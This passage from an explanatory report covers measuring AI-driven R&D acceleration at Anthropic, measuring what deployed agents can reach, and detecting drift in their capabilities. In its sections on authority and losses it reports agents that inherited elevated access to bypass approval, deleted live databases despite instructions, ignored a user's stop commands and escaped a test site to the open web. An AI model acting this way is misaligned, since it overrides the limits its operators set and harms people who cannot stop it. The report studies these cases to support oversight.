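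progress multiplier = *U*^*k*

where *U* is the productivity uplift and *k* is the elasticity of progress to researcher output. If an uplift of 40 is needed for a doubling, *k* = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19, and an uplift of 4 speeds up progress only 1.3 times. If *k* were 0.5, the uplift of 4 would already be enough. The argument therefore depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured well.

The productivity figure is also uncertain. METR (2026) reviewed a similar staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and thought it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its size and framing and because people judge such things poorly. It also thought Anthropic's argument neglected the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

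In an analysis he presents as his own opinion, Thomas Kwa of METR considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time on such work, even instant coding can at most double their output, and coding eight times faster multiplies it by about 1.8. A large speedup in one activity can therefore produce a smaller increase in a researcher's total output, and a still smaller increase in the rate of progress.

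Finally, Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than people first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person specified. This is good evidence against dramatic solo discoveries, but a laboratory can speed up without them if hundreds of researchers each finish their experiments sooner. Anthropic also acknowledges that it checked only positive claims, so it could not have found contributions that nobody had noticed.

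Together, the reasons make it unlikely that AI had doubled Anthropic's pace by April. But they are less independent than Anthropic suggests, because most rely on reports from its own staff.

### The measure from April to November

The next few system cards changed little. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on the old trend, and neither beat Mythos Preview, so they didn't enter the calculation. The trade publication R&D World reports their scores from the Opus 4.8 card as 154.1 and 155.5, against 158.3 for Mythos Preview, based on only 11 benchmarks. Anthropic refits the index for every card, so scores from different cards don't match exactly.

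In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 put Opus 5 at 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 at 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). Although 162.1 was nominally the highest score yet, Anthropic treated it as a tie and left Opus 5 out, which kept the slope ratios unchanged. Including it would probably have lowered the late slope, because it scored only 0.8 points above Mythos 5, which had come out in June, and even the old trend adds more than a point a month. Still, with so few models on the line, each decision to include or exclude one can change the ratio.

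Opus 5 was the first model of its class to score above the old trend, but Anthropic did not interpret this as a further bend. Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI.

Anthropic's confidential figures were closer to the threshold than its public wording suggested. The public version of its August risk report said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that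 catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. Its main result, published on 5 November, is that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR allowed for a wider range of 1.3 to 3 when it looked beyond the index. The index may exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

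Anthropic had reported 1.7 in its card for Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Those models also help distinguish a one-time jump from a change in slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but that the internal ones rule this out. An outsider who computes the slope from released models may therefore detect a change of pace months late.

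METR's findings also changed the explanation for the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, and estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Most of AI's contribution came from people working with AI assistance, which supports the objection that progress can accelerate without AI making discoveries on its own.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by October staff using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. If 80% of the extra 0.9 is due to AI, AI alone multiplied progress by about 1.7. The simple model above then gives a *k* of about 0.22 with an uplift of 12, or 0.39 with April's uplift of 4. Doubling the rate of progress would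 therefore take an uplift of between about 6 and 24, so Anthropic's April estimate of about 40 now looks too high.

An estimate of 1.9 with an interval that includes 2 doesn't settle whether the pace of progress has doubled. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned toward thinking it had not done so by July.

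According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors in a filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had judged in its card for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling.

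Counting expected acceleration partly makes up for the measure's slowness. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed a significant acceleration in the past only after it occurred. But a forecast is harder to check than a measured slope. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't name the future models or give the size or date of the acceleration Anthropic expects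 from them, so nobody outside could later tell whether the forecast had been right.

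## Measuring what the agent can reach

The invoice agent gained access to the payment system in July, but its test score doesn't reflect this because evaluators give an agent whatever access a test task needs. If one of January's tasks was to schedule a payment in a copy of the payment system, the agent could pass it without access to the real one, and gaining that access wouldn't make it pass more often. If no task involved payments, the new permission couldn't affect the score.

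Tests of an agent's safety have the same limitation. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that such tests fix the user's role in advance. The tests leave out what the user knew, when the user could have stopped the agent and whether anyone could have undone the result, all of which depend on how a company deploys the agent. To measure reach, the company has to examine the permissions, the limits and the people who check the work in the actual deployment.

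### Counting tools and permissions

The simplest measure is the number of permissions the agent has. Leaving aside its read-only view of the payment system, the invoice agent had four before July. It could read invoices, match them with orders, draft email and edit supplier records. Permission to schedule payments raises the count to five, but a second program for reading documents would also have raised it by one.

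The number of tools an agent has doesn't match the number of things it can do. Khoo and colleagues note that several search tools do much the same thing, while a single connection to GitHub lets an agent both submit code and read other people's proposed changes. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes three ways for ChatGPT to get into a user's Google Drive: a dedicated tool, a browser with the user's login, or a code-running tool with an access key. Removing the dedicated tool would lower the tool count, but an agent with a logged-in browser could still open the files.

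A better way to count tools is to group them by what they do. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 public tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted them into tools that read data (perception), analyse it (reasoning), or change something outside the agent (action). Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model on 81% of them.

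Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Srikumar and Nguyen's figure for the tools agents use comes from this result, but Stein measured how often people downloaded tools, not how often agents called them. Only 36% of published tools take action, so developers download these disproportionately often. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose more, from 21% to 71%. The number of public servers (programs that each offer a set of tools) that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

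Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of 19,388 servers, and assumed that each download of a server meant one use of every tool on it. The figures may mostly reflect developers trying tools out. They are good evidence that developers are giving agents more ways to act, but weaker evidence about agents in routine work, and they can't show how much any particular agent's reach has grown.

Counting tools also becomes less informative as general-purpose tools spread. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has a clear purpose and risk, but an agent with a browser can do whatever its logged-in websites allow. If the invoice company gave its agent a browser with access to the bank's website, that one tool might let it make payments, apply for loans and change the company's address. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the period Stein studied, and nearly all of those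 downloads were of tools that could act.

Agents may also start making their own tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Outsiders can count these servers because people still publish them, but Stein expects this method to stop working if agents build tools as they need them.

### Authority carried beyond its purpose

A company's list of permissions shows what it meant to allow, but an agent's actual authority can be wider. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. They classed 44 as "overextension of delegated authority", in which access granted for one purpose extends to other activities. The agent was working largely on its own in 28 of these cases, and a person took part at each step in the other 16.

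In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services assigned a bug to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, and Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access. This let it bypass the rule that two people must approve a change to a live system. Kiro deleted the environment to recreate it, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A list of the permissions granted to Kiro itself would not have included this inherited access.

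Access can also outlast the reason for it. Microsoft Copilot kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. In an incident that Wang and colleagues class under a different failure, a coding agent in the Cursor editor deleted a company's live database. It used an access key that someone had issued for managing internet domains but that also carried the authority to delete the database.

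These cases show how a permission list can be wrong, but they come from news reports and public databases, so 44 in 695 isn't an estimate of how often agents exceed their authority. The invoice company should check in each connected system what the agent's account can actually do, including anything it inherits from a group, a shared key or a person. If the agent has been running under a clerk's account, it may have been able to schedule payments since January, and July's decision would have changed the company's policy without changing what the agent could do.

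### The largest loss before someone intervenes

Another measure is the most that the agent could lose or destroy before a person stops it. For payments this is

*L* = *n* × *v* × *T*

where *n* is the number of payments the agent can make in a day, *v* is the largest amount it can send in one payment, and *T* is the number of days until somebody notices a problem and stops the agent.

Suppose the payment system accepts at most 20 payments a day from the agent, each of up to $5,000. Before July the agent couldn't send payments by itself, so its possible daily outflow was zero. After July it is 20 × $5,000 = $100,000. If a clerk reviews the payments every evening, *T* is one day and the largest loss is $100,000. If the agent works at weekends and the clerk doesn't, three days of payments can go out before Monday evening's review, and the largest loss is $300,000.

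*T* includes the time to notice the problem and the time to stop the agent, and either can be longer than the company expects. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it. Wang and colleagues describe a woman who saw an agent deleting her email and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it kept going. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had deleted more than 200 emails. The invoice company could measure *T* by planting a harmless wrong payment and timing how long its staff take to stop the agent.

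Sometimes an agent does damage before anyone has time to react. The Cursor agent deleted the database and its backups in about nine seconds. A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after somebody worded the request as routine administration. The export needed no approval and appeared in the log only afterwards. Wang and colleagues found 60 cases in which people could see the failure but had no real chance to prevent its effect. In 54 of them, the agent was working largely on its own. When an agent acts this fast, the most that can be lost is everything its permissions cover.

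The calculation should include a limit only if a system other than the agent enforces it. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent treats a prohibition in its prompt as a request to weigh against other requests. Replit's coding agent, for example, deleted a live database although the user had told it to make no changes. If the limit of 20 payments a day appears only in the invoice agent's instructions, the company should assume the agent could empty the account.

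The company can calculate this measure without running tests and update it as soon as a limit changes. But the measure doesn't show how likely the loss is. It also works best for money, because the company can estimate the loss from 20 wrong payments much more easily than the loss from 45,000 leaked records.

The zero for June is also too low if the clerk was careless. A clerk who approved every proposal without reading it would have paid the same false bills that the agent can now pay directly. If the clerk missed one false proposal in 20, an agent proposing 20 false bills a day, each for $5,000, would have got about $5,000 a day through. So how much the permission raised exposure depends on how well the clerk checked proposals, which the company could have tested by submitting a few false ones.

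### Working out what permissions allow together

To calculate a largest loss, somebody first has to think of the harmful outcome. Computing the agent's *closure* is a systematic way to look for such outcomes. The closure is everything the agent can get by combining its abilities and permissions, including by combining the results again. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) develops a formal version of closure for AI agents.

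The company starts by writing rules for what combines into what. Each rule has a set of ingredients *S* and a set of results *T* (no longer the time to intervene), and it applies only when the agent has every ingredient. For the invoice agent, three rules are enough:

- Reading invoices and matching orders yield payment proposals.
- Payment proposals and permission to schedule payments yield end-to-end settlement, in which the agent takes a bill from arrival to payment without a clerk.
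- Editing supplier records and permission to schedule payments yield payment to an unapproved party.

If *A* is the set of things the agent starts with, its closure cl(*A*) is the smallest set that contains *A* and also contains the results of every rule whose ingredients it contains. To find it, start with *C*₀ = *A* and repeat

*C*ᵢ₊₁ = *C*ᵢ ∪ {results of every rule whose ingredients are all in *C*ᵢ}

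until nothing new appears.

In June the agent starts with four items. The first rule adds payment proposals, and then nothing else applies, so the closure has five items. In July the agent starts with five. The first round adds payment proposals and payment to an unapproved party, and the second adds end-to-end settlement, for a total of eight. Spera calls the difference the marginal closure gain of a new item *x*:

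|cl(*A* ∪ {*x*})| − |cl(*A*)| = 8 − 5 = 3

The company granted one permission and the agent gained three things, one of which is a route to fraud.

To avoid checking every rule in every round, Spera's algorithm keeps a count of each rule's missing ingredients. It processes the agent's items one at a time, lowering the count for every rule that uses the item. When a count reaches zero, the algorithm adds that rule's results to the items still to be processed. With *n* items, *m* rules and at most *k* ingredients per rule, the running time grows in proportion to *n* + *mk*, so a company can run the algorithm every time somebody asks for a permission.

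The leftover counters can also be used to predict what a new permission would add. When the algorithm stops in June, the second and third rules each lack only one ingredient, which is permission to schedule payments. Before granting that permission, the company could have worked out that it would make two more outcomes reachable.

#### Safe separately, unsafe together

Spera calls a set of capabilities safe if its closure contains nothing on a list of forbidden outcomes. The paper's main theorem is that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe. The proof uses only three items and one rule, under which *u*₁ and *u*₂ together yield a forbidden outcome *f*. {*u*₁} and {*u*₂} are each safe, but {*u*₁, *u*₂} is not.

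For the invoice company, *u*₁ is editing supplier records and *u*₂ is scheduling payments. An agent that can only edit records can't pay anyone, and an agent that can only schedule payments can pay only the suppliers on record. An agent with both permissions can pay a forger, and so can two agents that have one each and pass work to each other. Approving each permission or each agent separately therefore cannot guarantee that the whole system is safe.

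Spera acknowledges that the underlying observation isn't new. Security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine privileges. The paper mainly contributes a way to apply the idea to agents.

Within this framework, removing something from a safe set always leaves it safe, so the company needs to recalculate only when it adds something. The company has to treat removing a safeguard as an addition to the agent's reach. For example, if the company stops requiring a clerk to confirm new bank details, the agent may be able to reach a new outcome even though it has gained no permission.

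Another of Spera's theorems is that an item adds less to the closure the more items the agent already has. The paper's three-item example contradicts this. Adding *u*₁ to an empty set gains one item, but adding it to a set that already contains *u*₂ gains two, *u*₁ and *f*. Similarly, permission to schedule payments would add one item for an agent with nothing else, but it adds three for the invoice agent. A company shouldn't assume that the tenth permission it grants matters less than the first.

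#### How often tools depend on each other

Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks to find out how common such joint dependencies are. In 42.6% of the records, at least one step needed two or more earlier results together. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

An automated rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench. Two people checked a tenth of those records by hand and largely agreed with each other, but the rule could still have counted too many or too few. Checks on two other datasets were pending when the paper came out. The paper's only author works at a company and has a provisional patent on the method, so independent replication matters more than usual. Even if the figure is accurate, it only measures how often ordinary tasks combine tools and doesn't measure how often those combinations are dangerous.

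The greater difficulty in practice is knowing the rules, because the algorithm derives only the consequences of what the company wrote down. If nobody knows about a connection, such as the folder whose files another program pays every night, no rule will mention it and the closure will be too small. General-purpose tools make this worse, because nobody can list everything a browser might combine with. The company can find some missing rules by studying past incidents and asking the people who run each connected system, but it should treat the eight items as a minimum.

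The count of eight also depends on how finely the company divides permissions. If it listed editing a supplier's name, address and bank details as three separate permissions, the count would go from 7 to 10 instead of from 5 to 8. The gain would still be three, but the increase would be 43% instead of 60%. The list of new outcomes is therefore more useful than the percentage.

### Empowerment

Information theory offers a measure that doesn't need a list of outcomes. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, defined an agent's *empowerment* as the capacity of the channel from its actions to what it later observes. A channel's capacity is the largest amount of information it can carry. Here it measures how much the agent's choice of action can determine what happens next. In symbols,

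empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*′)

where *A* is now the agent's action, *S*′ is the later state and *I* is their mutual information, the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

If the result of every action is certain, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about. An agent that decides whether to pay one bill has 1 bit of empowerment. An agent that decides separately on 20 bills can produce 2²⁰ combinations of paid and unpaid bills, so it has 20 bits.

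Empowerment is lower when the results of the agent's actions are uncertain, so it is a natural way to describe the clerk's role. If June's clerk paid every bill the agent proposed and no others, the agent already had 1 bit of control over each bill, and July's permission added nothing. If the clerk rejected half the proposals at random, the agent had about 0.32 bits of control over each bill, and the permission raised this to 1 bit.

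But empowerment doesn't depend on how much an outcome matters. Deciding whether to send a payment gives an agent 1 bit, whether the payment is $5 or $5,000. An agent that can write any ten letters in a memo field has log₂(26¹⁰) ≈ 47 bits, while one that decides whether to send each of 20 payments has 20 bits.

#### Estimating empowerment for language-model agents

For an agent that reads and writes text, nobody can list all the possible actions and states. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate the quantity from records of what agents did. Their method turns each observation and action into a list of numbers and trains two predictors. One predicts a later observation from the current one, and the other also uses the agent's action. The more the action improves the prediction, the more influence the agent had. The quantity they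 want is the average of

log [*P*(later state | current state, action) / *P*(later state | current state)]

If knowing the action doubles the probability of the state that actually followed, that step contributes 1 bit.

This quantity, which they call *effective* empowerment, measures the influence an agent has when it behaves as it normally does, whereas Klyubin and colleagues' definition measures the most influence it could have. Effective empowerment can therefore miss things that the agent is able to do but normally doesn't. If the invoice agent spends August paying genuine bills correctly and never changes a supplier's bank details, the estimate will not reflect its ability to pay a forger.

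Song and colleagues compared their estimates of empowerment with exact values in two small puzzles where they could calculate both. The estimates ranked states in much the same order as the exact values, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.94. They then tested four models on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. On three of its four sites, models with higher empowerment also did better at their tasks. The shopping site showed no such relation, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

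In their experiment most relevant to permissions, Song and colleagues changed one site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, against −0.094 for invalid ones. The method therefore identified when the agent gained access, although nothing in it specified that logging in was important. The estimates are rough, however. True empowerment can't be negative, and Song and colleagues attribute the negative values to their approximation.

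On the simulated Reddit site, a Qwen model had higher empowerment than its poor results would suggest, because in 40% of its runs it had left the simulation for real websites. Song and colleagues treat the score as artificially inflated. It is inflated as a measure of skill, but an agent that can get from a test site to the open internet does have more reach.

In a simulated retail job, by contrast, weaker models scored higher because they invented invalid tool calls and got many different error messages. Those models hadn't gained any useful influence. An invoice agent that sent badly formatted payment orders could score high in the same way without paying anyone.

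Song and colleagues also note that empowerment leaves out an agent's influence on other agents' beliefs and decisions. It would therefore not count the invoice agent's ability to persuade a manager to approve an order. Effective empowerment seems most useful for finding moments in an agent's records that deserve a closer look. Closure and the largest possible loss are better for assessing a new permission, because the company can calculate both before the agent uses it.

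### How skill and reach multiply

An outcome counts equally towards closure whether it takes two steps or twenty. A related measure takes the distance into account. Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define how reachable a state *s* is from the current state *s*₀ as

*R*(*s*₀; *s*) = max E[*γ*^*N*]

where *N* is the number of steps it takes to get there, *γ* is a discount between 0 and 1, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over everything the agent might do. They developed the measure to penalise agents for side effects, by checking which states had become harder to reach than they would have been from a baseline. A state that the agent can never reach has *R* = 0.

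The formula also shows how skill and reach combine. Suppose *γ* is the chance that the agent gets any one step right, and that a single failure ends the attempt. Then *R* is the agent's chance of completing the whole chain. Greater skill raises *γ*, and a new permission can make *N* finite where it used to be infinite.

Say that a forger's letter sets off a chain of six steps, ending in $100,000 of payments to the forger. The old model completes each step 80% of the time and April's model 90%. The expected loss, once the agent has accepted the letter as genuine, is *γ*⁶ × $100,000:

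| | A clerk schedules payments | The agent schedules payments |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | $0 | $26,000 |
| April's model | $0 | $53,000 |

The left column assumes that the clerk catches every false payment. In April, the better model adds nothing to this risk because the agent can't pay anyone. In July, the permission adds twice as much risk as it would have with the old model. A company that approved the new model because the agent had no access to money has to reconsider that approval when it grants the access.

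Greater skill can also lower the risk from accidents and outside fraud. April's model, for example, may be better at recognising a forged letter. If the old model accepts 10% of forged letters and the new one accepts 4%, the expected loss per letter falls from about $2,600 to $2,100, even though the new model is more likely to finish the chain. But if the agent itself were trying to divert money, greater skill would help it succeed. A general score that multiplied skill by reach would treat these cases alike.

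### Why the weights stay contested

To add up an agent's whole reach, the company would have to weigh its possible outcomes against each other, and each of the measures does this differently. The table compares July's change with three others that the company might make to its agent:

| Change | Tools or permissions | Closure | Largest daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule payments (July) | +1 | +3 | +$100,000 |
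| Add a second document reader | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise the limit per payment to $50,000 | 0 | 0 | +$900,000 |
| Send email without review | +1 | at least +1 | no clear figure |

July's change is the largest when measured by closure, but raising the limit is nine times as large when measured by possible loss, even though it doesn't let the agent take any new kind of action. Sending email could do the most damage if the agent wrote something false about a supplier, but no column measures that harm.

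Stein tried to measure stakes by matching tools to occupations, then scoring the occupations with a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people, money or reputations. Each tool's score therefore reflects the occupation rather than the particular task. For example, a tool that processes medical images gets the score of a medical job, although it can't authorise a prescription. Stein calls the absolute scores meaningless and uses them only for broad comparisons.

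The choice of weights also depends on whose losses count. Wang and colleagues found that the people harmed had often never used the agent. Amazon's customers in China had no say in letting Kiro fix a bug. If the invoice agent pays a forger, the genuine supplier waits for its money, and a measure of the company's own losses leaves out that delay. Khoo and colleagues similarly criticize a proposal to govern agents by tracking their authority, autonomy and accountability. They find the idea appealing but say it is hard in practice to quantify those dimensions or to set thresholds for them.

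The company can avoid part of the argument by listing forbidden outcomes, as Spera's definition of safety does. The finance director and the security officer may never agree on a dollar value for 45,000 leaked records, but they can probably agree that no agent should be able to pay an unapproved party by itself. July's change would fail that test without anyone having to assign a weight. But the list doesn't cover amounts. An agent that can pay approved suppliers $5,000 a day and one that can pay them $5 million a day would both pass, so the company also needs a limit on the largest possible loss.

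## Detecting change between full evaluations

The invoice company can recalculate its agent's reach whenever it changes a permission. But the agent's skill changed in October without a release or a decision, so nothing prompted the company to measure it again. To notice such a change before the next full evaluation, the company has to gather evidence while the agent is in use.

Between full evaluations, the company can detect changes in the agent's capabilities by giving it *probe tasks*, which have known answers, at regular intervals under fixed conditions. The company can also study *activity records* from the agent's real work, such as tool calls, finished documents, clerks' corrections and suppliers' complaints.

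### What probes and activity records can show

Probes keep the workload steady, so a lasting rise in the pass rate means the agent has changed, provided the scoring has not. They can also test things the agent never does in its daily work, such as writing a convincing fake purchase order. But they miss abilities that the company didn't think to include. An agent with a memory may also save the answers and reuse them the next week. The company can prevent this by giving the probes to a copy of the agent, deleting the copy afterwards and drawing different tasks each week from a large pool.

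Activity records are plentiful and come from real suppliers, but a change in them can reflect a change in the agent or in its work. Suppose the agent handles 95% of simple invoices correctly and 60% of complicated ones. If complicated invoices rise from 20% to 40% of its work, its overall success rate falls from 88% to 81%, although its ability hasn't changed. If it also improves on complicated invoices, from 60% to 75%, the overall rate is 87%, still slightly lower than before the mix changed.

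The company can correct for this by calculating a success rate for each kind of invoice and weighting the rates by January's mix. That works only for differences the company has recorded. For example, clerks may have noticed which awkward invoices the agent gets wrong and started handling those themselves. The agent's success rate would then rise even if the agent had not improved.

The records don't show abilities that the agent hasn't used. The records for June contain no payments by the agent, so nobody could have used them to predict how well it would schedule payments in July.

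### Reviewers who score differently

Someone also has to judge whether the agent's real work was good, and a change of judge can look like a change in the agent. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, a preliminary working paper from October, measured this effect in Zara, an agent that conducts job interviews by video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews against a checklist with nine parts, including latency, audio quality and conversation structure. The recordings came in 14 batches, roughly one a fortnight. One reviewer scored recordings in every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when another joined and began scoring about half of each batch. (A third scored part of a single batch.)

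The raw averages rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but the reviewer who joined in May scored interviews from the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the original reviewer did. Zhang and Esposito estimated this gap from the batches that both had scored and corrected for it, which raised the trend to 0.102 standard deviations a month. Between 9 May and 10 August, the agent's improvement raised the average by 0.48 and the change in reviewers lowered it by 0.34, offsetting most of the improvement.

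The original reviewer's scores alone give a similar trend, 0.124 a month, which supports the correction. But the same trend could appear without any improvement in the agent if both reviewers had grown more lenient over the summer.

A single allowance for strictness would not have been enough, because the gap between reviewers varied by what they were scoring. Compared with the original reviewer, the newer one was 1.40 standard deviations harsher on latency but only 0.13 harsher on conversation structure, and flagged fewer critical failures. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer across all batches. They apply the same rule to language models that act as judges, since a new version is in effect a new reviewer. An invoice company that switches judges should therefore rescore its stored outputs with the new one.

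A checklist can also miss a change that reviewers notice. On a test channel that micro1 used before releases, reviewers' overall impression of the agent fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 in early summer, while the checklist scores barely changed. One open question about overall quality is therefore worth keeping on an otherwise technical form.

#### Changes outside the release log

Micro1 released three changes to the live agent during the study. The largest jump in the corrected score, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the most recent release. Somebody may have changed a setting that the code repository doesn't track, or the vendor may have updated a model without changing its name. The candidates were also changing, with software jobs rising from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and the share of referred applicants falling from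 79% for April's job postings to 44% for August's. Zhang and Esposito could not tell which of these explained the jump.

They also estimated how quickly an evaluation goes out of date when nobody repeats it. If the estimate has variance *P* on the day of the evaluation, and unexplained changes add variance *q* each week, then after *h* weeks the variance is

*P* + *qh*

In a typical week, the score moved by 0.086 standard deviations for reasons not found in the release log, so *q* = 0.086² ≈ 0.0074. After about five weeks, the uncertainty had grown to 0.20 standard deviations, as large as the agent's biggest change around any release.

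The five-week estimate is uncertain even for Zara, with a 95% interval of 1 to 21 weeks. Nearly all the unexplained movement came from the jump in late May, and without it the data are consistent with no drift between releases. The study gives better evidence that a release log can miss a large change, although some of that change may have been in the candidates rather than in Zara. It measures how reliably an agent does one job, which isn't the same as what the agent is capable of.

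### Comparing tool use

A company can compare the agent's tool calls from one month to the next without asking anyone to judge them. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index made up of 12 measures, three of which concern tools. A chi-squared statistic compares how often the agent chooses each tool, and an edit distance compares the order of its calls. For the values that the agent enters into each tool, Rath uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

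*D* = Σ (new share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose the invoice agent can schedule a payment for the due date or for the same day. In August it chose the same day for 20% of payments and in October for 40%. The divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.10. It would be zero if the proportions were the same in both months. If October includes a value that never occurred in August, the divergence is infinite, so analysts usually add a small count to every possible value first.

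A divergence of 0.10 shows that the agent's payments differ from August's, but not why. More bills may have arrived late, the agent may have become hasty, or it may have learned about discounts for early payment, in which case the change is an improvement.

The agent's memory can produce such a shift without any change in skill. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories about a user's private habits, then professional tasks to which those habits were irrelevant. In one scenario, the memory records that the user skims novels, and the model errs if it chooses a quick check over a comprehensive one before merging a large product catalogue. Depending on the model, between 38% and 83% of the important settings moved to a worse value, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. These are worst-case rates, because the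 scenarios were built to provoke the effect. Still, a note that one manager hates waiting could plausibly lead the invoice agent to skip a check that it is able to do.

Rath tested the index only in a simulation of 847 workflows in office automation, financial analysis and compliance. The first 20 interactions of each workflow served as its baseline. Detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions, and the success rate was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. Because these results follow from how Rath modelled the agents, they show how the index behaves if agents drift that way, but not how often deployed agents do.

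*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) nonetheless cites the figure of 73 interactions as "observed data" about real agents, to support a claim that agents without adaptive oversight break some constraint within hundreds of operations. Marín and Chaudhary's system, RiskGate, calculates the KL divergence between an agent's recent tool calls and those from a reference period, and treats a large shift as a risk. They have not yet tested it empirically.

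### The cumulative-sum chart

Whatever the company measures, it needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Suppose it gives the agent 50 probe tasks a week, and the agent passes 58% of them, as April's agent did in the full evaluation. In an average week it passes 29, with a standard deviation of 3.5. If its true pass rate rose to 68%, it would pass 34 in an average week, but an unchanged agent could easily pass that many by luck. If the company tested each week separately at the 5% level, an unchanged agent would have a 74% chance of causing at least one false alarm in half a year.

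The *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up weak evidence from many observations. The company chooses the old pass rate *p*₀ and a new rate *p*₁ that it wants to detect. After each task, it adds a step *ℓ* to a running score:

- after a pass, *ℓ* = ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀)
- after a failure, *ℓ* = ln((1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀))

Each step is the logarithm of how much likelier the result is under the new rate than under the old one. If the score would fall below zero, the company sets it back to zero:

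*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *ℓ*ₙ)

The company raises an alarm when *W* reaches a chosen level *b*. To detect a rise in the pass rate from 58% to 68%, it adds 0.159 to *W* for each pass and subtracts 0.272 for each failure. Starting from zero, two passes bring *W* to 0.318, and a failure then lowers it to 0.046. Another failure would make *W* negative, so the company resets it to zero. Without this reset, months of ordinary results would leave a large negative total, and a later improvement would first have to cancel it.

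While the agent stays the same, the steps are negative on average and the score keeps returning to zero. After the agent improves, the steps are positive on average and the score climbs. An unchanged agent's score will still reach the alarm level eventually by chance. The *mean time to false alarm* is the average number of tasks before this happens, and the *detection delay* is the average number of tasks between a real change and the alarm.

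Raising the alarm level makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated measurements whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, a change too small to see on a plot. With an alarm level of 2, the chart detected the shift 60 observations later. A level of 1 would have detected it sooner but also produced a false alarm at observation 112.

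An alarm level of ln *γ* guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least *γ* observations. The delay is then approximately

ln *γ* / *D*

where *D* is the KL divergence between the new and old distributions. For pass rates,

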